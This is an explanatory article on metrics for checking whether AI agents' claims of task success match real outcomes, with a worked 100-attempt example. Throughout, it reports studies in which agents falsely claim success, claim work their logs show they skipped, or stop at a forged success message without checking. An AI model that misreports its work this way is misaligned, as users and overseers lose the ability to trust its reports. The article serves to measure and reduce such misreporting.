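# Metrics for the calibration of AI agents' claims of task success

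## Claims of success and the ways they can be wrong

An AI agent is a language model that works through a job in many steps. Given an instruction, it uses tools such as a command line, a web browser or a company's booking system, reads the results, and continues until it writes a final report. The report usually includes the agent's verdict on its own work. For example, a coding agent might write that it has fixed the bug and that all tests pass, or a customer-service agent might write that the refund is on its way. Some agents also estimate the probability that they succeeded, such as a 90% chance that the fix is correct.

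People who give work to an agent often read little besides its report. Calibration metrics compare the agent's claims about whether it succeeded with what actually happened, across many tasks. They help determine whether the agent's confidence is at the right level overall and whether it is lower on the tasks that went wrong. An agent can do well on one of these measures and badly on the other.

### Tasks, attempts and outcomes

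A *task* is one piece of work with a defined starting point and standard of success, such as repairing a function so that certain tests pass or cancelling an order. An *attempt* is one run of an agent on one task, from instruction to final report. The same agent can succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next, so evaluators often make several attempts at each task. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, Anthropic's guide for engineers, uses "trial" for an attempt, and other authors use "run" or "trajectory".

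The *outcome* of an attempt is 1 if it succeeded and 0 if it failed, according to a check independent of the agent's report. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent ends by telling the customer that the flight is booked, but the outcome depends on whether the database contains a reservation. The *success rate*, or base rate, of a set of attempts is the share with outcome 1.

The check has to be independent of the agent's report because the report is what is being tested. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) describes an airline agent that tells a customer it has updated the reservation and refunded $686 to their card, though the database holds no record of this. A grader given only the conversation might well pass that attempt.

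Independent checks can also be wrong. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 failed a test as written after finding a loophole in an airline's policy that got the user a better result. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, but kept only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because an earlier audit had found errors in the other 24. The agents' stated confidence matched the results noticeably better on the clean tasks. A wrong answer key can make a justified claim look false, so a surprising number of apparently false claims is a reason to examine the check as well as the agent.

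### What counts as a claim

A *claim of success* is a report, in words or in a status field, that the task is complete. Status fields are easier to work with than prose. In AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday jobs in email, payment and shopping apps, agents write "success" or "fail" to a database when they finish, so Advani could read the claims directly. But two of the four agent designs in that data wrote "success" every time they finished, regardless of the outcome. Advani excluded them because a field that never varies does not reflect the agent's assessment of its own work.

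Some agents stop without making any statement. For browser agents, *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) treats the action that ends a run as the equivalent of a claim. In one of its runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a product return on a shopping site, received a success message that the experimenters had forged, and declared the run finished at step five without checking the order status. A system that records a job as done when the agent stops is treating the stop as a claim of success, so its operators need to know how often that claim is false, even if it is debatable whether stopping asserts anything.

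*Stated confidence* is the probability of success, from 0 to 1, that the agent reports. The agent may give it in the final report or when asked separately afterwards.

A claim of success is narrower than the report around it. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, point out that an agent can describe unfinished work accurately, and can also finish the work and describe it wrongly. They sorted 339 disputed statements from real sessions between developers and coding agents. Overstated success was by far the most common problem, at 69.3%; the rest included misreported observations, evidence credited to the wrong thing and faulty technical explanations. (These were all statements that a user had challenged and the agent had then taken back, so the mix probably leans towards errors that users can catch.)

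Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, study agents' claims about the work they did rather than about its outcome. They asked agents to review a folder of files and checked the logs to see which files the agents had opened. They say an agent "overclaims" if it reports work that its own log shows it did not do, even if the resulting review is excellent. In 409 of 1,140 runs, the agent ended by explicitly and falsely claiming to have covered every file. Those runs missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of runs in which the agent had opened every file, so a false account of the work is a warning sign about the result. But an agent can misdescribe its work and still make a true claim about the outcome, for example by writing "all tests pass" without having run them, on code that does pass.

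### The four cases

With a yes/no report and a yes/no outcome, there are four ways an attempt can end.

| | The attempt succeeded (outcome 1) | The attempt failed (outcome 0) |
|---|---|---|
| **The agent claims success** | True success claim | False success claim |
| **The agent reports failure** | Denied success | Admitted failure |

A false success claim does the most obvious damage because it removes the reason to check. Yang and colleagues describe a user who reported errors about missing database tables. The agent added code to create the tables and wrote that they would now exist before anything queried them. The user restarted the server and got the same errors, which showed that the claim was false. The agent did not find the cause until the user complained. Its routine was discarding every command because each block of commands began with a comment.

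An admitted failure also leaves the work undone, but the user knows and can go elsewhere. A denied success wastes effort because someone redoes or discards work that was fine. Denied successes get little attention in the literature. Advani divides failed attempts into "false success", "honest failure" and an ambiguous remainder, but counts every attempt that passed the check as a true success, whatever the agent wrote about it, so denied successes have no category of their own.

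Real logs also contain attempts that fit none of the four. In *CURA*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) tested an agent that operates a desktop computer through screenshots and clicks. On 361 tasks from the OSWorld benchmark, it made 267 true success claims and 64 false ones. The agent had a dedicated action for declaring failure but never used it, so there were no admitted failures. The other 30 attempts ended without a claim of success. Seven of these failed, six because the agent ran out of steps and one because a content filter stopped it. The remaining 23 succeeded, but they should not be counted as denied successes, because the agent never said it had failed. An evaluator has to decide how to treat attempts like these before computing any metrics.

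### Calibration and discrimination

A single attempt shows whether a yes/no claim of success is right or wrong, but it can refute a stated probability only if that probability is 0 or 1. Judging any probability in between takes a collection of attempts. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026), an agent reviewed a proposed code change to the web browser qutebrowser and gave it an 82% chance of being correct. The change failed, but this is only weak evidence against the 82%, because 18 in every 100 such changes would fail even if the estimate were perfectly accurate.

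*Calibration* is agreement between stated confidence and observed success rate: claims made at 0.8 come true 80% of the time. Writing *c* for the stated confidence and *y* for the outcome, an agent is perfectly calibrated if

Pr(*y* = 1 | *c*) = *c*

for every value of *c* that it uses. Gather all the attempts on which it said 0.8, and 80% of them should have succeeded; do the same for 0.3, and so on.

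*Discrimination* is the degree to which successful attempts receive higher confidence than failed ones. It depends only on the order of the confidence values. If an agent's values all lie between 0.5 and 1, subtracting 0.3 from each does not change its discrimination, but may change its calibration a great deal.

Two made-up agents show how far apart these can be. Suppose each makes 100 attempts and succeeds on 60 of them.

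One agent reports a 0.6 chance of success on every attempt, and 60% of its attempts succeed, so it is perfectly calibrated. Its reports are useless for deciding which of the 100 results to check, because successes and failures get the same number. *CALIBER* (2026) and *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) both warn about language models that get good calibration results by stating their average accuracy on every question.

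The opposite agent says 0.9 on each of its 60 successes and 0.8 on each of its 40 failures. Its discrimination is perfect because every success ranks above every failure. But its calibration is poor, since attempts at 0.9 always succeed and attempts at 0.8, which should succeed four times in five, never do. A user who knows to set the threshold between 0.8 and 0.9 can sort the results without error, but one who takes the numbers at face value and accepts anything more likely than not will accept all 100, including the 40 failures. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) makes the same point with two answers, a wrong one at 0.9 and a right one at 0.99.

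The second agent is easier to fix than the first. With a record of past attempts, one can learn that 0.8 from the second agent means failure, and relabel its numbers accordingly. Relabelling can't help with the first agent because it always reports 0.6, which gives no information about which attempts went well.

In real agents as well, calibration can improve while discrimination gets worse. Rabanser and colleagues tested 14 models, with five runs per task, and asked the agents to rate their confidence after finishing. Calibration had improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination had also generally improved on τ-bench. On GAIA, a benchmark of general-assistant tasks that need web browsing and file handling, discrimination had mostly got worse, so tracking calibration alone would have shown only the improvement.

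Kaddour and colleagues told reviewing agents to look for bugs instead of asking them whether the code was correct. With GPT-5.2-Codex, this lowered the agents' confidence estimates by 0.11 on code that worked and by 0.12 on code that didn't. The estimates came closer to the true success rate but were no better at distinguishing working code from broken code.

### An example with 100 attempts

All the calculations from here on use one small data set, invented for illustration. In it, an agent makes five attempts at each of 20 tasks and states the same confidence on all five attempts at a task.

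| Tasks | Stated confidence | Successes out of 5, on each task | Attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 0.9 | 5 | 25 | 25 |
| 6–10 | 0.9 | 0 | 25 | 0 |
| 11 | 0.7 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| 12 | 0.7 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| 13–14 | 0.7 | 1 | 10 | 2 |
| 15–16 | 0.7 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 17 | 0.4 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| 18–20 | 0.4 | 0 | 15 | 0 |
| **All 20** | **mean 0.74** | | **100** | **36** |

By level of confidence, the agent succeeds on 25 of 50 attempts at 0.9, on 9 of 30 at 0.7 and on 2 of 20 at 0.4. The success rate is 36/100 = 0.36. The mean stated confidence is

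(50 × 0.9 + 30 × 0.7 + 20 × 0.4) / 100 = 0.74.

The *overconfidence gap* is the mean stated confidence minus the success rate, here 0.74 − 0.36 = 0.38. A gap this large is realistic. Kaddour and colleagues, who define overconfidence the same way, found reviewing agents that predicted 73% success when the true rate was 35%.

The example also needs yes/no claims, so a stated confidence of 0.5 or more counts as a claim of success and anything lower as a report of failure. The agent then claims success on every attempt at tasks 1 to 16 and reports failure on every attempt at tasks 17 to 20. Kaddour and colleagues use the same 50% threshold to turn estimates into predictions of pass or fail. This threshold is only a convention, and it is lenient, because most people who read "done" probably take it to mean much more than an even chance. With a threshold of 0.8, the agent would claim success only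 on tasks 1 to 10.

How successes are distributed across tasks matters as much as the totals. The agent reports 0.9 confidence both on five tasks it always solves and on five it never solves. At 0.7, results within tasks are more mixed. On task 11, the agent reports 0.7 for all five attempts, although four succeed and one fails, so its confidence can't help a user choose a working attempt.

No single number can describe these claims. An agent with the same 36 successes that reported 0.74 on all 100 attempts would have the same gap of 0.38, but nobody could use its identical reports to decide which tasks to check first. The gap also can't be used to calculate how many of the "done" messages were false. Someone choosing which results to inspect mainly needs the reported numbers to be in the right order, while someone who acts on every "done" without checking needs to know how many of those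 claims are false.

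## Collecting the claims and the outcomes

To compute a calibration metric, evaluators need to know what the agent claimed on each attempt and whether the attempt succeeded. They collect this data in quite different ways, and the differences can change the verdict on an agent. In the example with 100 attempts, ordinary decisions about unreadable reports and imperfect tests can move the overconfidence gap from 0.38 to anywhere between about 0.2 and 0.5.

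### When to ask, and whom

An agent can forecast success before it attempts a task or judge the work once it is finished. Kaddour and colleagues collected estimates at both points and during the attempt. Before the attempt, the estimating agent could read the task description and the existing code but could not run or change anything. During the attempt, it saw the work so far at 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps. Afterwards, it saw the proposed change and could explore the modified code. The estimate for the qutebrowser change was 45% before the work began and 82% after it was done. The forecast is needed to decide whether to give an agent the job, and the later judgement to decide whether to accept the result, so metrics computed on a mixture of the two don't measure calibration for either decision.

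In that experiment, every estimate came from a fresh agent running on the same model as the agent that did the work. So even after the attempt, the estimating agent had no memory of the failed commands and abandoned ideas along the way. Rabanser and colleagues instead asked the working agent. When it finished, they showed it its full conversation history, reminded it to consider whether it had met errors or left out steps, and asked for a number from 0 to 100. They did this because users of commercial models usually can't see a model's internal probabilities, and a separate judge adds cost and delay.

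The working agent has more evidence, and its "done" is the one that the user reads. A study of whether an agent's own reports are believable should therefore ask the working agent. Estimates from a fresh copy measure how good the model is as a reviewer, and not a neutral one. Kaddour and colleagues found that reviewers running on GPT-5.2-Codex rated their own model's changes 23 percentage points higher than those of another model family, while Gemini reviewers rated GPT's changes 19 points higher than Gemini's. (Some of this may be deserved, since GPT's changes did succeed more often.)

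The wording of the question also affects the reported confidence. For one change to the OpenLibrary website, which turned out to fail, a reviewer asked to judge whether the code was correct put the probability at 85%. A reviewer told to look for problems noticed that a later step would leave the new field out of the results, and put it at 25%.

The question also has to match the outcome. Chen, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Self-Awareness*, asked agents for the probability that a task was *feasible*, meaning that its requirements and environment allowed it to be completed properly. A request to recover eleven lost records is not feasible if only five ever existed. An agent may reasonably be 95% sure that a task is feasible and only 30% sure of completing it, so an evaluator who compared the 95% with success rates would find a large overconfidence gap that might not exist. Evaluators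 also need a rule for coding the outcomes of impossible tasks. The right response to the eleven-record request is to stop and explain why. If the evaluator codes that response as a success (outcome 1), the agent's honest "I could not complete this" looks like a denied success.

Asking an agent for its judgement can also change that judgement. Chen and colleagues asked agents once, in neutral terms, to reconsider. In simulated retail tasks, the agents corrected 57.9% of their wrong judgements about feasibility and reversed 2.5% of their right ones. The request also made agents give up on a few tasks that were possible. It is safer to record the first answer, and to ask only when the agent can no longer alter the work.

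Some evaluators ask the agent for its probability of success at every step. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026), a small language model stated with each action the probability that the whole attempt would succeed. All statements from one attempt have the same outcome, so longer attempts count for more. If failed attempts in the running example took 20 steps and successful ones took 10, the 100 attempts would yield 1,640 statements, and the success rate over statements would be 22% instead of 36%.

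An agent's confidence can also appear to predict success because it varies with the step number. In two of Hathidara's three test environments, a predictor that used only the step number and the length of the agent's output separated successful from failed attempts at least as well as the trained agent's confidence did. Comparing only statements made at the same step removes the effect of step number.

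### Reading a claim

A status field that never varies can still produce a plausible count of false claims. If the agent in the running example wrote "success" every time, it would make 64 false claims, compared with 46 when a stated confidence of 0.5 or more counts as a claim. But 64 is just the number of failures. Any agent that always wrote "success" and failed as many tasks would get the same count, whether or not it could tell which tasks had failed. Counting how often each status value occurs quickly reveals this problem.

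When there is no status field, the evaluator has to interpret text. Advani searched the agent's closing message in customer-service conversations for phrases that signal completion, such as "successfully" or "all set", and phrases that signal failure or a handover, such as "unable" or "transferred to a human". A failed conversation counts as a false success claim if its closing message matches only completion phrases. If the message matches both kinds of phrase or neither, the conversation is ambiguous.

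Of 1,730 failed conversations, the rule classed 616 as false success claims and 361 as ambiguous. False claims make up 35.6% of failures if none of the ambiguous messages was a claim of success, and 56.5% if all of them were. Advani compared the rule with human labels on 200 conversations and found 91.5% agreement, but the sample contained only conversations that the rule had classed as a false success or an honest failure, so the comparison does not test the ambiguous fifth. GPT-5, given the same definitions, agreed with the human labels less often than the rule did, at 83.5%.

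A more basic problem with text rules is that some models write little or nothing when they finish. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave coding agents series of 20 requests, each building on the code the agent had left after the previous request. The agent submits its work when it considers a request finished, and hidden tests then grade it. For five models, they took 60 submissions that failed the tests and 60 that passed, and looked for claims of success in the text. They counted a claim if the agent stated success in one of its last three messages and did not hedge in the final one.

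| Model | Failed submissions with a claim of success | Passed submissions with a claim of success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 98.3% | 96.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 96.7% | 98.3% |
| GLM-5.2 | 96.7% | 91.7% |
| Fable 5 | 65.0% | 26.7% |
| GPT-5.6 | 40.0% | 35.0% |

By this measure, GPT-5.6 makes less than half as many false claims as GPT-6 Astra. But both models submitted all of this work as complete, so every figure in the table becomes 100% if submission counts as a claim. Cuadron and Gupta warn that the rates depend on whether a model writes closing text. GPT-5.6's low rate of claims on work that passed supports this. If the model were holding back claims because it doubted its work, it should have claimed success much more often on work that passed than on work that failed.

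The rule can also be interpreted in different ways. It agreed with a language model's labels on 18 of 20 requests set aside for testing it. But when Cuadron and Gupta compared it with an independent re-implementation, the re-implementation lowered the share of failed submissions in which the agent claimed success after its last test run passed from 61.3% to 56.3%.

When comparing models, evaluators are safer counting a submission or a stop as the claim of success, because every agent that finishes does one or the other. Evaluators who control the prompt can do better by requiring every agent to end with a fixed statement of success or failure, then checking that each agent reports success on some tasks and failure on others.

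### Missing and malformed reports

Agents sometimes crash, run out of steps, refuse to answer, or write "fairly confident" where the instructions asked for a number. Evaluators can handle these attempts in several ways, each of which affects the measured calibration.

Hathidara enters 0.5 whenever the confidence is missing or malformed. On WebShop, a simulated shopping site, this affected most of the data for the untrained agent, which produced a valid number only 8% of the time. Its AUROC was 0.502. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen success has higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting one half, so 0.5 means no discrimination. But if 92% of the entries are the same default value, most comparisons are ties. Even an agent with perfect foresight would get only about 0.58 if it omitted 92% of its reports at random:

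0.92² × 0.5 + (1 − 0.92²) × 1 ≈ 0.58.

So the 0.502 is weak evidence that the untrained agent had no foresight. After training with a calibration reward, agents always gave a valid number and reached an AUROC above 0.8. Some of that gain could come from always giving a valid number, but probably not most of it. An agent trained without a calibration reward gave a valid number 56% of the time, which would allow an AUROC of about 0.90 by the same calculation, but it reached only 0.559.

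Four-choice questions have a more natural default. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang et al., 2026) replaces a refusal or an unreadable answer with a randomly chosen option at 25% confidence. It keeps these cases because excluding them would make models that refuse mostly on hard questions look better than they are. A random choice among four options is right a quarter of the time, so the substitute is calibrated by construction. Agent tasks have no equivalent default. An agent that does nothing useful to a broken program has almost no chance of repairing it, and a default of 0.5 is calibrated only if half of the attempts it is applied to succeed.

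Even the 25% rule may misrepresent the model's confidence. Most refusals in Confidence Bench came on questions about the exact wording of well-known books, such as *Harry Potter*. Most of those refusals were about copyright, so they don't show that the model was unable to answer correctly.

Rabanser and colleagues replace an unreadable reply with an estimate based on the number of errors during the attempt. This may well be a better guess than a constant, but it comes from the evaluator rather than the agent. If it works well, the agent's discrimination score will include discrimination that came from the error count.

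Leaving attempts out is simpler, but then the result describes only the attempts that remain. Advani excluded 3,120 AppWorld runs that had ended without a status, more than the 1,879 failed runs left for the analysis. Chen and colleagues compared two versions of an agent's surrounding software on command-line tasks and computed calibration for both on the same 46 tasks. This matching prevents a version from looking better because its reports went missing on harder tasks, but it does not show how either version would do on the other tasks. They computed AUROC from 71 valid reports for one version and 75 for the other, so their calibration and discrimination results describe different sets of tasks.

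The running example shows how much the choice of rule matters. Suppose that on tasks 7 to 10 the agent writes "nine in ten" instead of 0.9, and the software that collects the reports can't read it. All 20 attempts at these tasks failed.

| Treatment of the 20 unreadable reports | Attempts | Mean confidence | Success rate | Overconfidence gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read them correctly as 0.9 | 100 | 0.74 | 0.36 | 0.38 |
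| Drop the attempts | 80 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| Enter 0.5 | 100 | 0.66 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| Enter 0.25 | 100 | 0.61 | 0.36 | 0.25 |

Dropping the attempts shrinks the gap by a third, because the missing reports were all confident and wrong. If the same fault had affected tasks 2 to 5, where the agent also reports 0.9 confidence but always succeeds, dropping the 20 attempts would have raised the gap to 0.50 (mean confidence 0.70, success rate 16/80 = 0.20).

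An evaluator who can't recover the missing reports can still bound the gap, because the outcomes of all 100 attempts are known and each missing confidence lies between 0 and 1. Entering 0 for all 20 missing values gives a gap of 0.20, and entering 1 gives 0.40. The true gap, 0.38, lies within that range. Dropping the 20 attempts gives a single figure of 0.25, which is well below the true gap. If the range is too wide to be useful, too many reports are missing.

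### Errors in the outcome check

Let *p* be the true success rate, *a* the share of real successes that the check wrongly fails, and *b* the share of real failures that it wrongly passes. The measured success rate is

*p*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *p*)*b*,

and the overconfidence gap rises by *pa* − (1 − *p*)*b*, although the agent's reports have not changed.

In the running example, a check that wrongly fails a quarter of the 36 successes lowers the count to 27, and the gap grows from 0.38 to 0.47. A check that wrongly passes a quarter of the 64 failures raises the count to 52, and the gap shrinks to 0.22. If the check makes both errors, the count is 43 and the gap is 0.31, which looks close to the true 0.38 even though 25 of the 100 outcomes are wrong.

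Wrongly failed attempts matter most for agents that usually succeed. If an agent completes 95 of 100 tasks and claims success every time, five of its claims are false. A check that wrongly fails 5% of the completed tasks adds 4.75 apparent false claims on average, so nearly half of the apparent false claims come from errors in the check.

The airline tasks in τ-bench show the effect in real data. The 24 faulty tasks that Rabanser and colleagues set aside had wrong answer keys, keys that contradicted the airline's stated policy, or ambiguous instructions. Success rates were all higher on the 26 clean tasks than on the full 50, and calibration improved more noticeably than the other aspects of reliability they measured. Discrimination barely differed. Wrong labels should reduce it too, because they count some high-confidence successes as failures, but the effect was apparently too small to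 detect. The comparison removes the faulty tasks instead of correcting their labels, so it can't separate the effect of wrong keys from that of ambiguous instructions, which may have lowered the agents' real success rate.

Weak tests have the opposite effect, and nobody complains about them because everything appears to work. Cuadron and Gupta's hidden tests check the new request and rerun the earlier tests that passed before it, so they can miss damage to earlier behaviour only where no test covers it. In 38.5% of the cases where an agent broke something for the first time in a series of requests, its code passed every test for the new request and damaged only earlier behaviour. A check limited to the new request would have accepted the code in all of these cases. In one case, GPT-5.6 had added three labels that programmers attach to a function to turn it into a command. The next request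 was to make the labels work in combination. The agent rewrote them, tested the combination and reported that implementation and validation were complete, but two of the labels no longer worked alone. Under the narrower check, its report would count as a true success claim.

Using a language model to check outcomes can introduce far larger errors. Cuadron and Gupta had ten models review finished code without seeing the hidden tests. Seven accepted between 77% and 95% of the wrong implementations, and the other three rejected between 41% and 58% of the correct ones. In the running example, a reviewer that accepts 77% of failures and 90% of successes would report a success rate of about 82%, which would make an agent that is overconfident by 0.38 appear slightly underconfident.

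Evaluators can test the check before relying on it. Cuadron and Gupta kept a request only if its new tests failed on the old code and passed on the developers' own solution. This catches tests that pass everything and tests that fail the reference solution, though a correct solution that differs from the reference might still fail. They also reran failures, and 60 of 4,787 involved a failing test that passed the second time. Evaluators can also read a sample of attempts by hand, which should include passes as well as confident failures. Correcting only the failures removes errors that make the agent look overconfident but leaves wrongly passed attempts, which hide overconfidence.

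### Tasks with several requirements

When a task has several requirements, an evaluator can count it as a success only if all of them are met, or give partial credit. In Cuadron and Gupta's experiment, Claude Opus 5.5 completed 84.0% of individual requests, but only 66.7% of its 20-request series ended with every test passing, and only 55.8% did so without missing a request or breaking anything along the way. A stated confidence of 0.84 would be calibrated for single requests, 0.17 too high for the finished series, and 0.28 too high by the strictest standard. Partial credit can make an accurate agent look severely underconfident. An agent that knows it met only nine of ten requirements should put its chance of complete success near zero, but partial credit would record the outcome as 0.9. All-or-nothing scoring is better for claims that a task is "done", because most users will take the word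 to mean that every requirement was met. An evaluator interested in partial progress can ask for a separate probability for each requirement and score each against its own result.

### What to store for each attempt

Most of these choices can be revised later if the evaluator has kept the raw material. For each attempt, that means:

- the task's identifier and version, the attempt number, and the agent's model, instructions and tools;
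- how the attempt ended: submission, declared failure, crash, refusal or step limit;
- the status field and the closing messages, word for word, with any label of the claim and the method that produced it;
- the exact confidence question, when the evaluator asked it, which agent answered, and what that agent could see;
- the raw reply and the number read from it, with any substitute value in a separate column;
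- the result for each test or requirement, the overall outcome, and the version of the check;
- the final state of the files or database, so that a corrected check can grade the attempt again;
- the full log of commands and their output. From such logs, Cuadron and Gupta found that in at least 43 of 300 failed submissions, the agent's own test output had already named a test that the grader later failed.

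## Counting false claims of success

In the example with 100 attempts, the agent claims success 80 times, and 46 of those claims are false. Evaluators usually report such a count as a "false success rate", but they don't all divide it by the same total.

| | Succeeded | Failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent claims success** | 34 | 46 | 80 |
| **Agent reports failure** | 2 | 18 | 20 |
| **Total** | 36 | 64 | 100 |

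### Three denominators

| Rate | In the example | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Share of failures claimed as successes | 46/64 = 72% | When the agent fails, how often does it claim success? |
| Share of claims that are false | 46/80 = 57.5% | When the agent claims success, how often is it wrong? |
| Share of attempts with a false claim | 46/100 = 46% | How many false claims will 100 attempts produce? |

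Statisticians call the share of failures claimed as successes the false positive rate, and the share of success claims that are false the false discovery rate. A user who has just read "done" needs the false discovery rate, because the user can see the claim but not the outcome. The false positive rate describes how the agent behaves when it fails, so it suits a developer who wants the agent to admit failure more often. The share of all attempts that end in a false claim of success helps an operator estimate how much repair work to expect.

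The three rates can move apart when the success rate changes. Let *p* be the success rate, *s* the share of successes that the agent claims, and *f* the share of failures that it claims. Then

share of attempts with a false claim = (1 − *p*)*f*,

share of claims that are false = (1 − *p*)*f* / [(1 − *p*)*f* + *ps*].

In the example, *p* = 0.36, *s* = 34/36 and *f* = 46/64. Suppose the agent moves to easier tasks and succeeds 90% of the time, while *s* and *f* stay the same. It still claims success on 72% of its failures, but only 7.8% of its claims of success are now false, and only 7.2% of its attempts end in a false claim. Two reports could therefore give figures of 72% and 7% for the same agent on the same tasks.

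### Denied successes

An agent that reported failure on all 100 attempts would make no false claims of success, but it would be useless, because its user would have to check or redo the 36 attempts that worked. An evaluation that reports the false-claim rate therefore also needs to report how often the agent calls a success a failure. The agent in the example does this on 2 of its 36 successes, or 5.6%.

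The rate of denied successes also depends on the denominator. The same two attempts are 10% of the agent's 20 reports of failure, which is the relevant figure for someone deciding whether to discard work that the agent says it could not finish.

False claims of success and denials of real success are rarely equally harmful. In the coding sessions that Yang and colleagues studied, dealing with a false or unsupported claim after the user had challenged it took an average of 4.3 further user turns and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time. These figures exclude any harm done before the user noticed. A denied success may lead only to a quick check of work that turns out to be fine, or to redoing the work completely.

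### False claims in customer service and everyday apps

Advani made the most detailed count so far, using two benchmarks. One is τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, in which agents serve simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a telecom company. Advani took 9,876 conversations by eight models from the benchmark's public leaderboard. The models succeeded in 8,146 of these and failed in 1,730. The phrase-matching rule classed 616 of the failures as false success claims.

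On the sample of 200 that Advani checked by hand, the rule agreed with human labels at a Cohen's kappa of 0.86. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The human reader confirmed 92 of the 100 sampled false success claims. If that share holds for all 616, about 570 are clear cases. Most disagreements were over messages that the human found ambiguous, so the rule's errors seem to come mainly from mixed messages rather than outright misreadings.

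The other benchmark is AppWorld. Excluding the designs that always wrote "success", Advani's data include 1,879 failed runs with a status, and that status was "success" in 1,425 of them. The runs used older models, such as GPT-4o and LLaMA-3.

Advani publishes the share of failures claimed as successes. The other rates follow from the published counts.

| | τ²-bench | AppWorld (runs with a status) |
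|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 82% | 24% |
| Share of failures claimed as successes | 616/1,730 = 35.6% | 1,425/1,879 = 75.8% |
| Share of claims that are false | at least 7.0% | 1,425/2,014 = 70.8% |
| Share of attempts with a false claim | 616/9,876 = 6.2% | 1,425/2,468 = 57.7% |

The 7.0% (616 of 8,762 claims) is a minimum because it assumes that all 8,146 successful conversations closed with a claim of success. Advani did not classify the closing messages of those conversations, and if some contained no claim, the share of false claims would be higher.

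False claims of success were about twice as common on AppWorld as on τ²-bench as a share of failures, and about nine times as common as a share of attempts. Most of the extra difference arises because the AppWorld agents failed far more often and so had many more chances to make a false claim. Their reports of failure were much more reliable than their reports of success. They wrote "fail" 454 times, and Advani counts 454 honest failures, so there were apparently no denied successes.

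The AppWorld figures also depend on which runs count. The two remaining designs stopped without writing a status in another 1,042 runs. Including those runs would lower the share of attempts with a false claim from 57.7% to 40.6%. Including the designs that always wrote "success" would raise the 75.8% figure, because every status they gave a failed run was a false claim.

The rate varied widely between domains. False success claims made up 45% of failures in the airline tasks and 47% in the retail tasks, but only 3% in telecom, where there were 15 cases. In telecom, the simulated customer can also act and check whether a step worked. Advani suggests that this independent check may suppress false claims, which is plausible because the customer can see whether the phone works. But telecom is the only domain in the data with such a check, and it also differs from the others in other ways, so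 Advani treats the explanation as a hypothesis.

On τ²-bench, the share of failures claimed as successes ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview, with the two Claude models at roughly 30–35%. On AppWorld, it ranged from 67% for LLaMA-3 to 89% for DeepSeekCoder. Although the Qwen model reasons at length before it answers, Advani found that its reasoning on false claims consisted mostly of arguments that the requested action should have worked, without a check of the database. A model that seldom fails can have a high percentage but make few false claims, so these percentages don't rank the models by how many false claims a customer would meet.

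Agents can make more false claims per attempt on harder tasks even when they claim success on a smaller share of their failures. In Advani's AppWorld results, agents claimed success on 88.2% of their failures at the easiest level, 76.0% at the middle level and 70.1% at the hardest. At those rates, an agent that failed 10% of the easiest tasks and 70% of the hardest would make about 9 false claims per 100 attempts at the easiest level and 49 per 100 at the hardest.

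Agents also seem to reach false claims in different ways depending on the task's difficulty. At the easiest level, runs that ended in a false claim made 23 calls to the apps on average, compared with 37 in runs that admitted failure, so the agents that made false claims seem to have stopped too soon. At the hardest level, runs that ended in a false claim made more calls than those that admitted failure, 51 compared with 34.

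### Counting without an outcome check

Outside benchmarks, operators usually have no answer key, so they might ask a language model to judge from the transcript whether the agent succeeded. Advani tested five models as judges on 295 τ²-bench conversations, with several prompts. The best combination of model and prompt reached an AUROC of 0.64 at separating false success claims from true ones, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Giving the judges the full task specification, including the expected actions, did not help.

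The claims being checked influenced the judges' scores. Three of the judges scored conversations with confident closing language as more complete than conversations with an admission of failure, by 0.27 to 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1, whatever the real outcome. An operator who used such a judge to estimate a false-claim rate would therefore tend to miss false claims, and would miss more as agents learned to write more confidently.

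Advani trained a simple classifier on word frequencies in conversations with known outcomes, and it did better than the judges. It reached an AUROC of 0.83 on tasks that were not in its training data. When it flagged the most suspicious 10% of conversations, it caught 72% of the false claims, compared with 13% for the best judge. Half of the flagged conversations were false alarms. Its AUROC fell below 0.7 when it was trained on airline conversations and tested on retail ones, or the reverse. It is therefore useful for choosing which conversations to inspect, but only once an operator has labelled examples from the same kind of work.

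Advani reports an even larger advantage on AppWorld, 0.95 for the classifier and at most 0.54 for the judges, but this comparison did not test whether they could separate true "success" statuses from false ones. Every run in it had failed, so a perfect judge of completion would give all of them the same verdict and score exactly 0.5. The classifier only had to separate failed runs marked "success" from failed runs marked "fail", which anyone can do by reading the status field.

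### How much a claim is worth as evidence

A user often has some idea of how likely the agent is to succeed before reading its report. The *likelihood ratio* of a claim measures how much the claim should change that estimate. It is the share of successes that the agent claims divided by the share of failures that it claims, or *s*/*f*. In terms of odds (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure),

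odds after the claim = odds before the claim × *s*/*f*.

In the example, the ratio is (34/36)/(46/64) = 1.3. An agent that always claims success has a ratio of 1, so its claims should not change a reader's estimate of whether it succeeded.

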